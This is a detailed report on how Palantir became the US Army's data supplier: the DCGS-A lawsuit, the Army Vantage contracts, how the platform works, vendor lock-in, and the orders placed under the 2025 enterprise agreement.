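# The US Army's 2025 Palantir enterprise agreement and the Army Vantage data platform

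## How Palantir became the Army's data supplier, 2016 to 2024

Palantir Technologies is an American company that sells businesses, police forces, intelligence agencies and the armed services software for combining and analysing large collections of data. Army Vantage, the US Army's data platform, has run on Palantir's commercial software since 2019. Soldiers and officials use it to bring together records on people, equipment, supplies and money from separate Army systems. On 31 July 2025 the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir that lets it and other defence agencies buy up to $10 billion of the company's products over ten years. The Army merged 75 contracts into the agreement, 15 prime contracts and 60 related ones.

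### Contracting terms

A prime contractor holds its contract directly with the government. A subcontractor works for the prime contractor, which may add a mark-up, called a pass-through fee, when it bills the government for the subcontractor's product.

A contract's ceiling is the most the government may buy under it, and an obligation is money the government has legally committed. News reports tend to lead with the ceiling, which can be much higher than the obligation. When the Army extended Vantage for a year in December 2023, Defense Daily reported a ceiling of $115,046,590 and an obligation at the time of $35,640,785.

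In a sole-source purchase, the agency holds no competition because it says only one supplier can meet the need. The Army bought Vantage through an "other transaction" agreement, a contract outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal purchases. FedScoop's *Inside Palantir's support of the Army's massive data problem* explains that the Defense Department can use such an agreement to pay for a fairly small prototype, then give the developer a production contract if the prototype succeeds. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The 30-Year-Old Procurement Law Behind the Pentagon's Marketplace Push* reports that the department's obligations under these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024.

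### The lawsuit over DCGS-A

Palantir's standing with the Army was initially poor. The two disagreed over the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), the Army's main system for processing and distributing intelligence and weather information. In 2014 the Army began planning a second version, Increment 2, because the first version's data architecture was about ten years old and nearly obsolete. Palantir urged the Army to buy a finished data platform and add to it. Palantir sold such a platform, Gotham, which the Marine Corps already used at every major command.

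The Army chose to build the new system, and on 23 December 2015 it invited companies to bid to be the sole architect, developer and integrator. The government would reimburse the winner's costs. Palantir protested unsuccessfully to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that also hears complaints about federal contracts.

According to GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc* (2016), the Army argued that buying a platform from one firm and hiring another to integrate it was risky, because the government would in effect be guaranteeing that the parts fitted together. A contracting executive added at the hearing that the government would be paying for the integration code, so it would have access to that code and could support the system itself afterwards. GAO accepted that no commercial product met every requirement and that one responsible integrator was a reasonable choice.

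Palantir sued in the Court of Federal Claims on 30 June 2016. It relied on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which obliges agencies to buy commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable". A commercial product, roughly, is one of a kind that private customers ordinarily use and that a company has sold or offered to the public. Minor changes for a government buyer do not disqualify it. Before inviting bids, an agency must research the market and then use the results to determine whether commercial products exist that

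- meet its requirements,
- could meet them after modification of the product, or
- could meet them if the agency modified the requirements to a reasonable extent.

Judge Horn (2016), in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, found that the Army had never made that determination. A July 2014 market study for the Army by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, recommended a hybrid approach, in which the Army would buy commercial cloud services and a commercial data platform, then integrate further applications. An Army analysis of July 2015 also rated a hybrid highest. Yet the Army's market research report, dated 13 July 2015, concluded that the work "cannot be procured as a commercial product", and Horn found nothing in it about products that the Army might have modified. The Army issued a formal finding on the question only on 1 July 2016, the day after Palantir sued and six months after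 the call for bids.

Government lawyers replied that Palantir could have bid like anyone else. Judge Horn called this "somewhat disingenuous" because a fixed-price offer of a finished product would have broken the terms of the cost-reimbursement contract. That contract also required accounting systems that Palantir, as a seller of commercial products, did not have. Horn did not accept that delay would harm national security, since the Army expected development to take years. In November 2016, Horn permanently barred the Army from awarding a contract under that call for bids and told it to comply with the 1994 law first.

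The government appealed, arguing that Horn had added duties absent from the statute and had failed to presume that officials acted properly. The Federal Circuit rejected both arguments in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018). It focused on three functions that the Army had said were not commercially available: data fusion, intelligence support for cyber operations, and an upgrade to the "integrated backbone" that links the services' systems. The Army had given no analysis for any of them, and its own files held evidence that Gotham might supply the first two and work with the third. The court accepted that an agency need not put its determination in writing, but it found that the Army's record did not show that the Army had made one.

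GAO asked whether hiring one integrator was reasonable, and it may well have been. The courts, reviewing much the same record, asked whether the Army had first considered buying a commercial product, as the statute required. The ruling therefore entitled Palantir only to serious consideration. Federal News Network reported that the judges stressed they were not ordering the Army to buy Palantir's product, and that this was the first time an appellate court had ruled on a vendor's attempt to enforce the commercial preference.

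By then the Army had changed course. Federal Compass' *Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A) Capability Drop 1* dates a Palantir contract for a commercial version of the system to 8 March 2018, six months before the appeal ruling, and lists eight offers and a ceiling of $876 million. Reports disagree about when Palantir beat the defence contractor Raytheon for the work. The journalist Jen Judson gives 2018, while MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley's data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence* presents it as 2019 news. Most likely, the Army signed the overall contract in 2018 and chose Palantir for the first order under it in 2019, because Raytheon's spokesman referred to an "initial delivery order" and promised to compete for later ones.

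Ralph White, then GAO's head of procurement law, told MuckRock that the government generally does not ask commercial sellers about their costs or profits, though it would for a system made to government specifications. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, welcomed the end of "reinventing the wheel" but worried that agencies would have to buy without the usual controls that protect taxpayers.

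### From the Army Leader Dashboard to Army Vantage

In July 2017, while the appeal was pending, the Army started a separate project on its business records, initially called the Army Leader Dashboard. This time it asked for a commercial product from the start. General Mark Milley, the Army's chief of staff, wanted to see the state of the force without sending staff to hunt for figures. Summey (2019) reports in *Army Leader Dashboard, creating insight-driven decisions* that Army data sat in hundreds or thousands of systems that mostly did not communicate, and that the authoritative source was sometimes a spreadsheet on a supply sergeant's desk.

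The U.S. Army's *Army Leader Dashboard Draft Statement of Work* (2018) shows how much procurement thinking had changed since 2015. It specified that the product "shall be commercially available now". Each contractor would have five business days after the award to give one senior leader a working dashboard with sample data, and thirty days to put it on the Army's unclassified and secret networks for that leader and up to twenty alternates. A second phase would connect 25 more data sources and add 150 leaders, including some at battalion level and below.

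The Army issued the final call on 10 May 2018 and chose five firms in August. Palantir's share was $750,000, according to the award notice in FBO Daily's *Army Leader's Dashboard* (2018). FedScoop reported that the other four were Microsoft, Accenture, Deloitte and Ernst & Young. By the end of the year the Army had cut the five firms to two, and both prototypes went onto Milley's desktop for comment. Palantir therefore won its place by competing against large rivals, which is evidence against any claim that the Army drifted into using its software.

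The project grew before the contest was over. Milley was impressed by the prototypes and wanted all Army data brought in. *The Army's Vantage Point* (Summey, 2020) describes how, in September 2019, the project team began sending trainers and developers to the 82nd Airborne Division three days a week. The tool had been for generals, but it now served company commanders as well.

Palantir received the production agreement in December 2019, and the Army renamed the dashboard Army Vantage. The agreement covered one base year and three option years and could reach $458 million. The base year accounted for $110 million, which Brody's *Palantir to Help Integrate Army Data Under Other Transaction Agreement* mistakenly gives as the four-year value. The Army exercised the first option in December 2020 for up to $113.8 million (Edwards 2020) and the second a year later for $116.3 million (Cooper 2021).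 Subtracting the amounts for these three years from $458 million leaves roughly $118 million for the third option year, which began in December 2022.

The $115 million award of December 2023 added a fifth year after the original four had run out, and it extended Vantage to 15 December 2024. It is easily confused with that third option, but was separate from it. The award was worth $115.04 million if the Army used every option, of which the Army had awarded $97.35 million, according to Palantir's announcement, carried in Intelligence Community News' *Palantir to continue operating US Army Vantage program*. The extra year raised the most the Army could spend under the 2019 agreement to about $573 million.

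### The plan for a replacement

The Army needed the extra year because a successor was late. It had placed Vantage under a new office called the Army Data Platform (ADP), which began asking companies about alternatives in January 2023. The U.S. Army's *Request for Information for Army Data Platform* (2023) called for a speed and scale "that current Army capabilities cannot provide" and listed a planned contract award between January and March 2024. Also in January 2023, Gabe Camarillo, the Army's under secretary, said the Army was moving away from relying on a single vendor.

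On 30 November 2023, the Army issued a fuller request for what it now called ADP 2.0, the planned replacement for Vantage. Breaking Defense's *Army asks industry for best acquisition approach for Vantage data platform re-compete* describes a design in which several companies would hold places on one contract and compete for orders. The data would sit in a layer open to any vendor's technology. Each part of the Army would own its data and publish it in a form others could use, an arrangement known as a data mesh. Officials asked companies how to write a contract that kept the platform and its tools "vendor agnostic". If the plan had worked, the Army could have replaced one supplier's tool without moving the data.

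Eight weeks later the same programme asked industry a much narrower question. In a notice excerpted in OrangeSlices AI's *RFI*, officials wrote that the need for Vantage would outlast the 2019 agreement. They asked companies whether they were certified partners for Foundry, the Palantir product on which Vantage is built, and whether they had run Foundry for 45,000 users. The Army was now looking for other firms to operate Palantir's software while it worked out how to replace that software.

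The two efforts split in September 2024. On September 26, the Army published an advance notice for ADP 2.0, open to all bidders. The next day, it announced a follow-on contract for Vantage. That notice, the U.S. Army's *Army Vantage, Sole Source, Follow-on, PEO EIS ARDAP* (2024), said the Army was not seeking proposals.

### The renewal of December 2024

The Army awarded the follow-on to Palantir on 13 December 2024. According to the official notice, reprinted in SAM Daily's *Army Vantage, Sole Source, Follow-on, PEO EIS ARDAP* (2024), the contract was worth $400.7 million if the Army used every option, with a ceiling of $618.9 million. Some headlines reported the ceiling as the price. The initial term was twelve months, and the Army could extend it up to six times, by six months each time, for a maximum of four years.

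Contracting officers justified the lack of competition by saying that only one responsible source could meet the need. They wrote that Palantir was the sole supplier, had no authorised resellers and held proprietary rights in the software. If nobody else could sell the software, Foundry partners could have competed only to provide the related labour. In 2016 the Army had told GAO that it wanted a custom-built system partly so that it would have the code. Eight years later it had a working commercial platform, and Palantir's ownership of the code was one reason for not inviting other bids.

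Officials gave the press a more practical reason. Cassandra Reilly, the product manager for ADP, said in Defense One's *Army eyes data platform upgrade for 2025* that the contract let the Army keep Vantage running while it planned the successor. Ellyn Kocher, a spokesperson, said it would bring no new features to the system's roughly 100,000 users, though Palantir promised a continuous supply of new AI tools in its statement on the same award. The contract also required all data, workflows and visualisations to move to the new platform eventually, although the Army was still developing a strategy for the move. These officials argued that the Army could not yet do without Vantage, and none of them claimed it was better than a rival product.

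On 20 December, a week after the award, the Army released draft bidding instructions for the planned successor, ADP 2.0, and it briefed companies on 16 January 2025. The draft called for a mix of large and small suppliers and, as MeriTalk reported, a vendor base that would change over time. On 26 March 2025, the Army put the contract on hold indefinitely. In its notice, which appears in HigherGov's *Amendment 2* (2024), the Army gave no reason beyond a review of the programme's strategy. It signed the enterprise agreement with Palantir four months later, and in December 2025 it used that agreement to order another year of Vantage for $68.9 million, according to HigherGov (2025).

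## How Army Vantage works and what would be hard to move

The Army buys Vantage as "software as a service", meaning it pays for access while Palantir develops and maintains the product. Vantage consists of Foundry, the Army data loaded into it, and the dashboards and other tools that soldiers, civilian staff and contractors have built on top. A successor could take over some of these layers almost unchanged but would have to rebuild others.

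### From source records to a commander's screen

Bruce Jette, then the Army's head of acquisition, explained the original problem with a story about a leader who asks how many tanks there are. In Summey's retelling, the answer takes a week because the question passes down a chain of people until someone goes out in the rain to count tanks in a parking lot.

To see how Vantage works, suppose a captain commands a company of 14 tanks and wants to know how many could leave for an exercise on Monday with full, qualified crews. The example is hypothetical, but Army teams have built Vantage tools for both crew rosters and maintenance.

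The captain needs maintenance, personnel and training records, which are stored in different systems. Vantage collects them through a component that HigherGov lists as the Vantage Data Connection Adapter. According to Palantir's *Interoperability*, Foundry keeps incoming data in its original format, such as CSV. Foundry can also read tables that stay in another company's storage, which Palantir calls virtual tables, so the Army doesn't always have to copy the data.

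The records then go through pipelines, sequences of programmed steps that clean and combine data. The maintenance system might list each tank by serial number, while the training system might list crews under two spellings of the same unit name. A pipeline makes the names consistent, removes duplicates and joins the tables. Programmers can write these steps in languages such as Python, or arrange them on screen in a Foundry tool called Pipeline Builder. Palantir's *Multimodal Data Plane (MMDP)* names two open-source engines that run such steps: Spark, which processes data in batches, and Flink, which processes it as it arrives. If the maintenance pipeline runs once a night, the captain sees maintenance data from the previous night.

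At this stage the data is still rows in tables, which the ontology turns into objects that stand for real things. Palantir's *Ontology building* distinguishes the elements that describe an organisation (objects, properties and links) from those that let people do something (actions, functions and security rules). Each of the captain's tanks becomes an object with properties such as its serial number and repair status, and with links to the soldiers in its crew and any open repair order. Palantir's *Core concepts* defines an action type as a set of changes that a user can make at once, together with any side effects. One example could be "Assign soldier to crew", which would change the link between a soldier and a tank and might also send the change to another Army system.

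Access controls determine what the captain can see and do. Administrators grant roles for the whole ontology or for a single resource within it. Foundry can identify users through an organisation's existing login system and restrict data by role, classification or the purpose for which someone needs it. A clerk might therefore see that a soldier is unavailable without seeing the medical reason.

The captain then opens a dashboard showing that 11 of the 14 tanks work and nine of those have full crews. FCW (2020) reported that people can build such dashboards without writing code. Programmers can build more complex applications on the same objects.

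AIP adds language models to these steps. The captain could ask in plain English who might fill the empty seats. A workflow made in AIP Logic, a tool for building language-model functions without code, would look up the relevant objects and suggest qualified soldiers. Whoever builds the workflow decides whether the captain must approve the crew change or the workflow makes it automatically. At an Army competition in April 2026, judges scored entries on a scale from basic data processing (level 0) to fully automated action (level 4), according to *Soldiers don't wait for AI. They build it* (Sulzona and Daker, 2026).

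None of these steps fills in a missing record. If a mechanic has not reported a faulty transmission, the captain's screen still shows the tank as ready.

### Users and uses

In 2021, leaders used Vantage to track soldiers' COVID-19 vaccinations against the Pentagon's deadlines, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Vantage gives leaders accurate view of Soldier COVID-19 vaccinations*. Finance staff could compare accounting and contract records to find unspent contract money that the Army could use elsewhere.

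By December 2021, two years into the production agreement, Palantir had brought more than 30,000 datasets from over 160 systems into Vantage, according to *Palantir to Extend Army Data Analytics Support Under 116M Contract* (Cooper, 2021). The platform had more than 43,000 active accounts in November 2022, according to an Army fact sheet quoted by Inside Defense. Judson reported that by December 2024 it drew on roughly 180 sources and had over 100,000 users. Part of that increase in users may come from a different way of counting, because the Army still put the number at 45,000 when it asked contractors about the system in January 2024.

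On 26 September 2025, eight weeks after the Army signed the enterprise agreement, its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, ordered all Army organisations to start moving their business and readiness data to Vantage. His order, *Army Data Modernization and Centralization to Vantage* (U.S. Army, 2025), gave commands 90 days to produce a plan and until 31 March 2026 to finish. The move was "not optional", though a command could request an exception if it justified the cost and the effect on its mission. The Army had seven approved data platforms, and Garciga made Vantage the central one for data that the Army holds under Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. He said Vantage would also supply data to AI tools on the other platforms.

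On 3 April 2026, three days after the deadline, the Army opened a new Data Operations Center. The announcement, the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Data Operations Center, Giving Warfighters Decisive Edge* (2026), still described much of the service's information as fragmented across legacy systems. The Army plans to merge several tools for analysing personnel data into Vantage, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Human Resources continuous transformation*.

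### The Vantage Edge competitions

In February 2026 the office of the Army's vice chief of staff ran a three-day online competition, Vantage Edge, to redesign the platform's home page. More than 200 people took part, and 16 teams competed. Explaining the need for a redesign, Sulzona and Daker (2026) wrote in *Soldiers across the Army compete in 'Vantage Edge' to redesign the future* that many soldiers and leaders did not know about existing Vantage dashboards, such as Weapons 360, ATIS and First Alert, so units had wasted resources building their own versions. The home page had not been updated for more than two years and suited software developers better than ordinary users.

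That finding is awkward for a platform meant to give everyone the same figures. Two units that build separate readiness dashboards from the same data may define "ready" differently and reach different totals.

The second competition, from 6 to 10 April, drew more than 300 participants and 42 teams, who built AI workflows with AIP. Entries included a legal assistant for commanders handling disciplinary cases and a tool for assigning crews in mechanised units. The winning team, from Corpus Christi Army Depot in Texas, built a dashboard that combines data on materials, labour and budgets for aircraft maintenance. Palantir engineers taught the classes and helped teams during the event, and Palantir employees sat on the judging panels.

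For one entry, a team from the Army Corps of Engineers, which is acquiring more than 4,200 tracts of land along the southern border, cut a process of several weeks to a couple of days. Sulzona and Daker reported an average time saving of 87% per tract. They did not explain how the team measured it or whether the faster process produced more errors, and Daker led the organising team, so the figure is best read as a promising claim about one task.

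The counts of datasets, accounts and competitors show that people use Vantage, but not that commanders make better decisions with it than they would without it. A useful audit would compare Vantage's readiness figures with physical inspections of the same units, or check whether leaders who used the platform moved parts and people sooner.

The way units work may also be a bigger obstacle than access to the software. In November, Myers (2026) reported in *The Army wants its units to use more data* that many units are not built to use more data. The Army Reserve was still training people on Vantage in August 2026. Daniel Fuhrman, the chief warrant officer leading the effort, said that the force receives more data than people can process (Lau, 2026, *Army Reserve leader boosts readiness through 'decision advantage'*).

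### What a successor could reuse

When the Army announced in May 2025 that it intended to negotiate the enterprise agreement, it promised "consistent Army data rights and open system design". The notice, *Enterprise Agreement (EA) for IT Commercial Solutions* (U.S. Army, 2025), does not define those rights. The Army's requirement for the 2024 Vantage contract, set out in its advance notice, is more specific. Palantir must make data available either in its own tools or to the government's third-party tools and other data platforms. Palantir holds the rights to the software that makes the data useful, and neither statement gives the Army that software.

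Palantir argues that its platform is open enough for customers to combine it with rival products, and calls it an "unwalled garden". *Vendor Lock-In Analysis* makes a detailed case against this. It was published by CSA-in-a-Box, a project that promotes Microsoft's competing Azure cloud and so has an interest in making Foundry look hard to leave. But the analysis examines Foundry part by part, and on several points its account is compatible with Palantir's.

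#### Data

Raw data would be the easiest part to move. Many of the originals remain in the Army systems that supply Vantage. Palantir makes cleaned and combined data available by default in Parquet and Iceberg, open formats that many other products can read. Other software can fetch it through standard connections such as JDBC, which programs commonly use to query databases.

CSA-in-a-Box objects that no JDBC or direct storage route bypasses Foundry. The objection conflicts with Palantir's claim only if "access" means access without Palantir's software running. The Army can copy data out while it has a working subscription. It would be wise to do so before the subscription ends and to include any changes users made through actions in Vantage, since the original systems might not hold them.

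Because Foundry supports outside storage, the Army could also limit its dependence by keeping its main tables in Iceberg on storage it controls and letting Foundry read them there. This would resemble the vendor-neutral data layer planned for ADP 2.0. Garciga's order to centralise data in Vantage conflicts with this approach, unless the Army meets the order with virtual tables.

#### Pipeline code

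Customers can export their pipeline code, which Palantir stores in Git, the standard system for tracking software versions. The logic that joins a tank's maintenance record to its crew would still apply on another platform, but the code would need editing because Foundry programs contain Palantir-specific instructions about which datasets to read and write. CSA-in-a-Box allows four to eight weeks to convert 50 to 200 pipelines. Steps that staff arranged visually in Pipeline Builder would take more work to convert because they are defined in Foundry's own format.

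#### The ontology

Critics and Palantir disagree most about the ontology. Palantir says customers can access every element through a programming interface and configure it with JSON, a widely used text format. CSA-in-a-Box says Foundry cannot export an ontology in the industry's standard formats and no other product can run one. It rates this as the most serious form of lock-in and estimates that rebuilding a complex ontology would take three to six months.

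Both descriptions can be accurate. A successor could extract a list stating that tanks have crews and crews have soldiers, but it would then have to recreate what happens when someone uses that model, such as the checks before a crew change and the messages sent afterwards. Palantir's *The Ontology system* presents this combination of data, logic, action and security as the product's main strength, but it also makes the product hard to replace. *Data Sovereignty*, published by Stardog, which sells rival data-modelling software, argues that a customer that cannot reproduce or run the model elsewhere may own only "the raw materials".

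#### Access rules

User identities should be fairly easy to carry over, because they can stay in the Army's own login systems. The permissions attached to ontology objects would need rebuilding and testing. A wrongly copied rule could do more harm than a broken dashboard, because it might show personnel or secret data to the wrong people.

#### Applications and AI workflows

Reports made in Microsoft's Power BI or in Tableau, both of which Palantir supports, could be connected to a new data source. CSA-in-a-Box says that Foundry offers no export format for applications made in Workshop, its own application builder, and that a customer would have to rebuild each one. Applications that programmers write with Palantir's development kit would be harder to move than the reports but easier than the Workshop applications, because their code is in a common programming language but calls the Foundry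 ontology throughout.

In AI workflows, too, some parts would be easier to replace than others. Foundry lets customers choose among language models from several companies or register their own, so the Army could change models without leaving Palantir. Leaving Palantir would require rebuilding the AIP Logic workflows that use those models. In April 2026, the Army put the winning entries from the second Vantage Edge into use, which added to the work it would have to redo.

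Because units built duplicate tools, a move would look larger than it needs to be. The Army could first find out which dashboards people use and which duplicate each other, then rebuild only the ones worth keeping. CSA-in-a-Box recommends that Foundry customers start an inventory of their applications, pipelines and ontology definitions long before they plan to leave.

#### Training and Army standards

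Some Foundry skills would transfer to another platform, although CSA-in-a-Box rates their transferability as zero. Someone who writes Foundry pipelines in Python can use Python elsewhere, and a logistics officer who has learned to question a readiness figure can still do so with other software. But knowledge of Palantir's screens and tools would lose its value, and tens of thousands of users would need at least some retraining.

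The Army's own work on defining its data depends much less on Palantir. The Army has appointed data stewards and adopted a six-step method for developing data products that works on any platform. INFORMS's *Data as a Strategic Asset* (2026) reports more than 150 validated products in the Army Data Catalog. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of datasets in Vantage, although products and datasets are not directly comparable. If a dataset has no agreed definition, a new supplier might have to work out its meaning from the pipeline code.

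#### The cost of moving

CSA-in-a-Box estimates that leaving Foundry costs $1.8 million to $5.2 million and takes six to 18 months. The estimate almost certainly does not apply to the Army, because it appears to assume a far smaller installation than one with 180 sources and 100,000 users. If it did apply, money would hardly be an obstacle, since the higher figure is less than 8% of the $68.9 million that the Army committed to Vantage for 2026. The numbers are also rough, with one to two weeks for extracting and checking data in one passage and one to two months in another, so the project's ranking of the parts is more useful than its prices.

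The British defence ministry has described the difficulty in stronger terms. In December 2025 it announced that it would give Palantir a three-year, £240.6 million agreement without competition. *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025) states that changing supplier would mean rebuilding the data architecture, getting new systems accredited for secret information and retraining staff. The ministry also expected the change to disrupt current operations and work with NATO allies. It had reason to stress these problems because it had to justify a direct award, and its systems differ from Vantage. But the US Army would also face accreditation and disruption to operations, which a commercial estimate could easily leave out.

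Other governments have accepted such costs. According to The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money*, a French intelligence service replaced Palantir with a domestic rival.

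## What the 2025 enterprise agreement provides and what has been ordered

Palantir was a subcontractor on 60 of the 75 contracts that the Army merged into the enterprise agreement, according to Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal*. In DefenseScoop's *Army plans big shakeup in software buying practices*, Garciga says the Army began working on agreements of this kind in November 2024. The Army was still planning a successor to Vantage then, so it was preparing to replace Palantir's platform while also preparing to make Palantir's products easier to buy.

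### How buying works

Danielle Moyer, executive director of Army Contracting Command at Aberdeen Proving Ground, told Breaking Defense that when the Army bought software, it used to write a single contract line asking for a capability, and companies would offer a whole package. The enterprise agreement instead lists products separately from services and gives unit prices for each product at different quantities.

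An office that wants to buy through the agreement must first select Palantir through a competition or get approval for a sole-source purchase. It can then place an order without renegotiating the terms, and the Army charges no fee for using the agreement (Lynch 2026, *Smarter Acquisition*). One team manages the contract and delegates the authority to place orders.

The menu is also meant to stop offices from buying too much. Gabe Chiulli, chief technology officer of the Army's Enterprise Cloud Management Agency, gave the example of an office that has 50 users but expects to grow. Under a long contract it might have bought 100 licences at the start, but now it can buy 50 and add more as needed.

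Prices are fixed in advance, so Palantir bears the loss if an order costs more to deliver than it expected. HigherGov lists the agreement as a commercial purchase, exempt from the federal cost accounting standards. The Army therefore has to judge the prices mainly by comparing them with what other customers pay. Moyer mentioned clauses that match commercial prices, but said she was speaking of enterprise agreements in general, not necessarily Palantir's.

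#### Direct purchase

If a prime contractor buys $1 million of Palantir licences for an Army system and adds a 10% fee, the Army pays $1.1 million. The 10% is illustrative, because the Army has not said how large the fees were. The Army also may not know that the system contains Palantir's software. Moyer contrasted this with buying a tank, where anyone can see the brand of the wheels. Under the agreement, the Army buys the same licences itself for $1 million. Moyer said the Army would use the agreement to buy Palantir's part even if another company won a future programme with Palantir as its subcontractor.

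A prime contractor may earn its mark-up, for example by making sure the software works with the rest of the system. Direct purchase therefore brings back some of the integration risk the Army cited in the DCGS-A dispute. Lynch writes that enterprise contracts remove pass-through costs "where it makes sense", so the Army could keep paying an integrator on difficult jobs.

#### Volume discounts

The agreement gives larger discounts for larger purchases. Moyer said the Army was also considering terms that would give a discount if the previous year's purchases reached a certain amount. The Army has not published the discount rates.

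Discounts of this kind save money, but they can also make it less attractive to give part of the work to a rival. Suppose, for illustration, that Palantir takes 10% off all purchases in a year, or 15% if they reach $100 million at list prices. The Army buys software with a list price of $110 million and pays $93.5 million. If it moves $20 million of that, at list prices, to another supplier, it falls below the threshold and pays Palantir $81 million for the rest. Its payments to Palantir fall by only $12.5 million, although the software it moved had cost $17 million after the discount. The rival must charge less than $12.5 million to be the cheaper choice.

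#### Limits and other buyers

A single order can be worth up to $1 billion, according to HigherGov, and buyers can place orders until July 2035. Other defence agencies may use the agreement but do not have to. According to HigherGov, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's computing, used the agreement to try Palantir's software in its financial operations. The Missile Defense Agency instead used a separate purchase order to buy an $8.9 million data and AI platform from Palantir in February 2026. HigherGov lists that order as open to competition and shows one bid.

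### Why the Army chose only Palantir

On Friday, 23 May 2025, the Army announced that it intended to negotiate with Palantir and gave other companies until the following Wednesday to respond. The Monday in between was a public holiday. The announcement was a "sources sought" notice, which agencies use to identify possible suppliers, and it did not invite bids.

The main justification in the U.S. Army notice is that only Palantir "can directly provide the full suite of their commercial solutions", and that it could do so with active authorisations at all the relevant impact levels. The Defense Department uses impact levels to grade how sensitive the data in a cloud service may be, and a service needs approval for each level at which it operates. The Army also cited Palantir's existing connections with hundreds of Army and joint military systems.

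The claim that only Palantir can sell its full range of products is a reasonable argument for merging 75 Palantir contracts if the Army has already decided to keep using those products. But the claim is nearly true by definition, since few companies let a competitor sell their full range, and it does not address whether another company's data platform could do the same work. The existing connections are a better reason to stay with Palantir, though the Army has them because it has bought from Palantir for years.

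The notice also describes the earlier contracts as won by Palantir "through rigorous competitive selection". That description fits the original Vantage prototype but not the Vantage contract in force at the time, which was a sole-source award according to the notice in SAM Daily.

#### The promise about competition

Contracting officers posted two versions of the notice that morning, about 90 minutes apart. Both include a promise that the agreement "will NOT substitute competition on ANY future programs". The earlier U.S. Army version also includes a promise that it "will not give any competitive advantage on future programs". The later version omits that sentence without explanation.

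Under the enterprise agreement, an office with approval to buy from Palantir can order at prices and terms already set, while a rival without such an agreement still has to negotiate a contract. The Army can reduce this advantage by signing similar agreements with other suppliers, and by March 2026 it had 14 enterprise contracts in all.

According to Lynch, orders for work that the Army moved over from the old contracts need no new competition, while orders for anything else are "subject to competition". An office can also order after getting a sole-source approval, so the rule does not guarantee rivals a chance to bid on every new project. Its effect also depends on what counts as old work. An office that adds users and functions to a tool it already has could describe the purchase as a continuation or as something new.

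#### The promised review

The Army also said it would reassess the consolidation every 18 to 24 months. It repeated this when it republished the notice on 31 July 2025, the day of the award. Counting from that date, the first review is due between 31 January and 31 July 2027.

The notice does not specify who will carry out the review, what they will measure or whether the Army will publish the result. A useful review would compare current prices with those in the old contracts and find out what other vendors could offer for at least some of the work. If officials only confirm that 75 contracts were combined into one, they will learn little about whether Palantir is still the best choice.

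#### One bid or no competition

The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, said in its award announcement that "Bids were solicited via the internet" and reported one bid. HigherGov's contract record lists the same award as "Not Competed" and cites the rule that allows a purchase from the only responsible source.

The contract record is more reliable than the announcement. The Army posted a notice online and Palantir made an offer, which probably explains the announcement's wording. But the notice had already named the company the Army meant to negotiate with. Other firms could object or describe their products, but not compete for the contract.

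### The right to stop buying

Army officials say the agreement does not tie the Army to Palantir. The Army must buy a guaranteed minimum, which Moyer declined to disclose, but after that it does not have to use the contract again. She told Breaking Defense that if a better deal or another competitor appears, "we can come off it without any repercussions". Garciga said the Army could "gracefully exit" because it would not have put in a lot of money up front that it could not recover.

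This is a credible description of the contract. Military buyers had committed more than $400 million by the end of 2025, which is probably well above the minimum. Most of the larger orders last about a year, so the Army could let each expire without paying for the rest of the decade.

The right to stop ordering is less useful if the Army has no replacement for Palantir, because it would have to keep paying for Vantage while it switched to one. None of the officials said whether Palantir must help with the switch or keep Vantage running until it is done. A clause requiring both, at a price agreed in advance, would make leaving more practical.

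### The savings claim

In March 2026 the Army reported that it had replaced 118 contracts with 14 enterprise contracts over eight months, an 88% reduction. Lynch writes that the effort "could save the Army up to $5.3 billion" over the life of those first agreements.

The Palantir deal falls within the eight months, so the 75 contracts it replaced probably make up almost two thirds of the 118. The other 13 agreements would then have replaced 43 contracts. Lynch does not give Palantir's share of the $5.3 billion in savings, which may not be two thirds because the contracts may differ greatly in value.

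She also does not say how much the Army would have spent without the agreements, and the choice of this baseline can greatly change the estimated saving. If a licence has a list price of $100, and the Army used to pay $80 and now pays $75, the saving is $25 against the list price but only $5 against the previous price. The estimate might also assume that the Army would have bought the same quantity either way. The Army expects its use of Palantir's products to grow, so it could pay less for each licence and still spend more in total.

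Some savings are very likely. One set of terms takes less staff time to manage than 75, and removing a reseller's mark-up lowers the price unless Palantir raises its own. But the $5.3 billion is an upper estimate for 14 agreements, and too little information has been published to check it or to work out how much applies to Palantir.

### What the armed forces have ordered

Federal Compass' *Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions* puts total obligations at $414.1 million, about 4% of the ceiling, and lists 20 orders up to 30 December 2025. Several orders have grown since then, and buyers have placed more. The table gives the latest figures for the six largest orders, partly from Voidly's *PALANTIR USG INC — Department of Defense* (2026), which republishes records from USAspending, the government's public spending database.

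| Order | Obligated | Date of record | End date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System for the CDAO | $270.1 million | 24 March 2026 | 31 May 2029 | Voidly |
| Army Vantage | $68.9 million | 12 February 2026 | 15 December 2026 | Voidly |
| Navy licences | $62.7 million | 5 March 2026 | 29 January 2027 | HigherGov |
| Army Forces Command | $52.0 million | 19 December 2025 | 30 September 2026 | Voidly |
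| Unified Universe of Transactions | $45.2 million | 9 February 2026 | 8 February 2027 | Voidly |
| Army intelligence licences and support | $16.5 million | 13 March 2026 | 15 March 2027 | HigherGov |

The largest order provides the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and targeting software, to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which supplies it to the whole US military. Federal Compass listed the order at $252.5 million, and it grew by about $18 million in the following months. Some Army organisations also buy Maven themselves. Army Sustainment Command placed an order worth up to $3.2 million in January 2026, according to HigherGov.

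The Unified Universe of Transactions order is for the whole Defense Department. In auditing, a universe of transactions is a complete list of the entries behind an organisation's accounts. The intelligence order covers licences and Palantir field staff for "Capability Drop 2", which, judging by its name, appears to continue the work Palantir won on DCGS-A. Smaller orders pay for a property accountability tool, a new user interface for an Army logistics system and software for the Army's military intelligence school.

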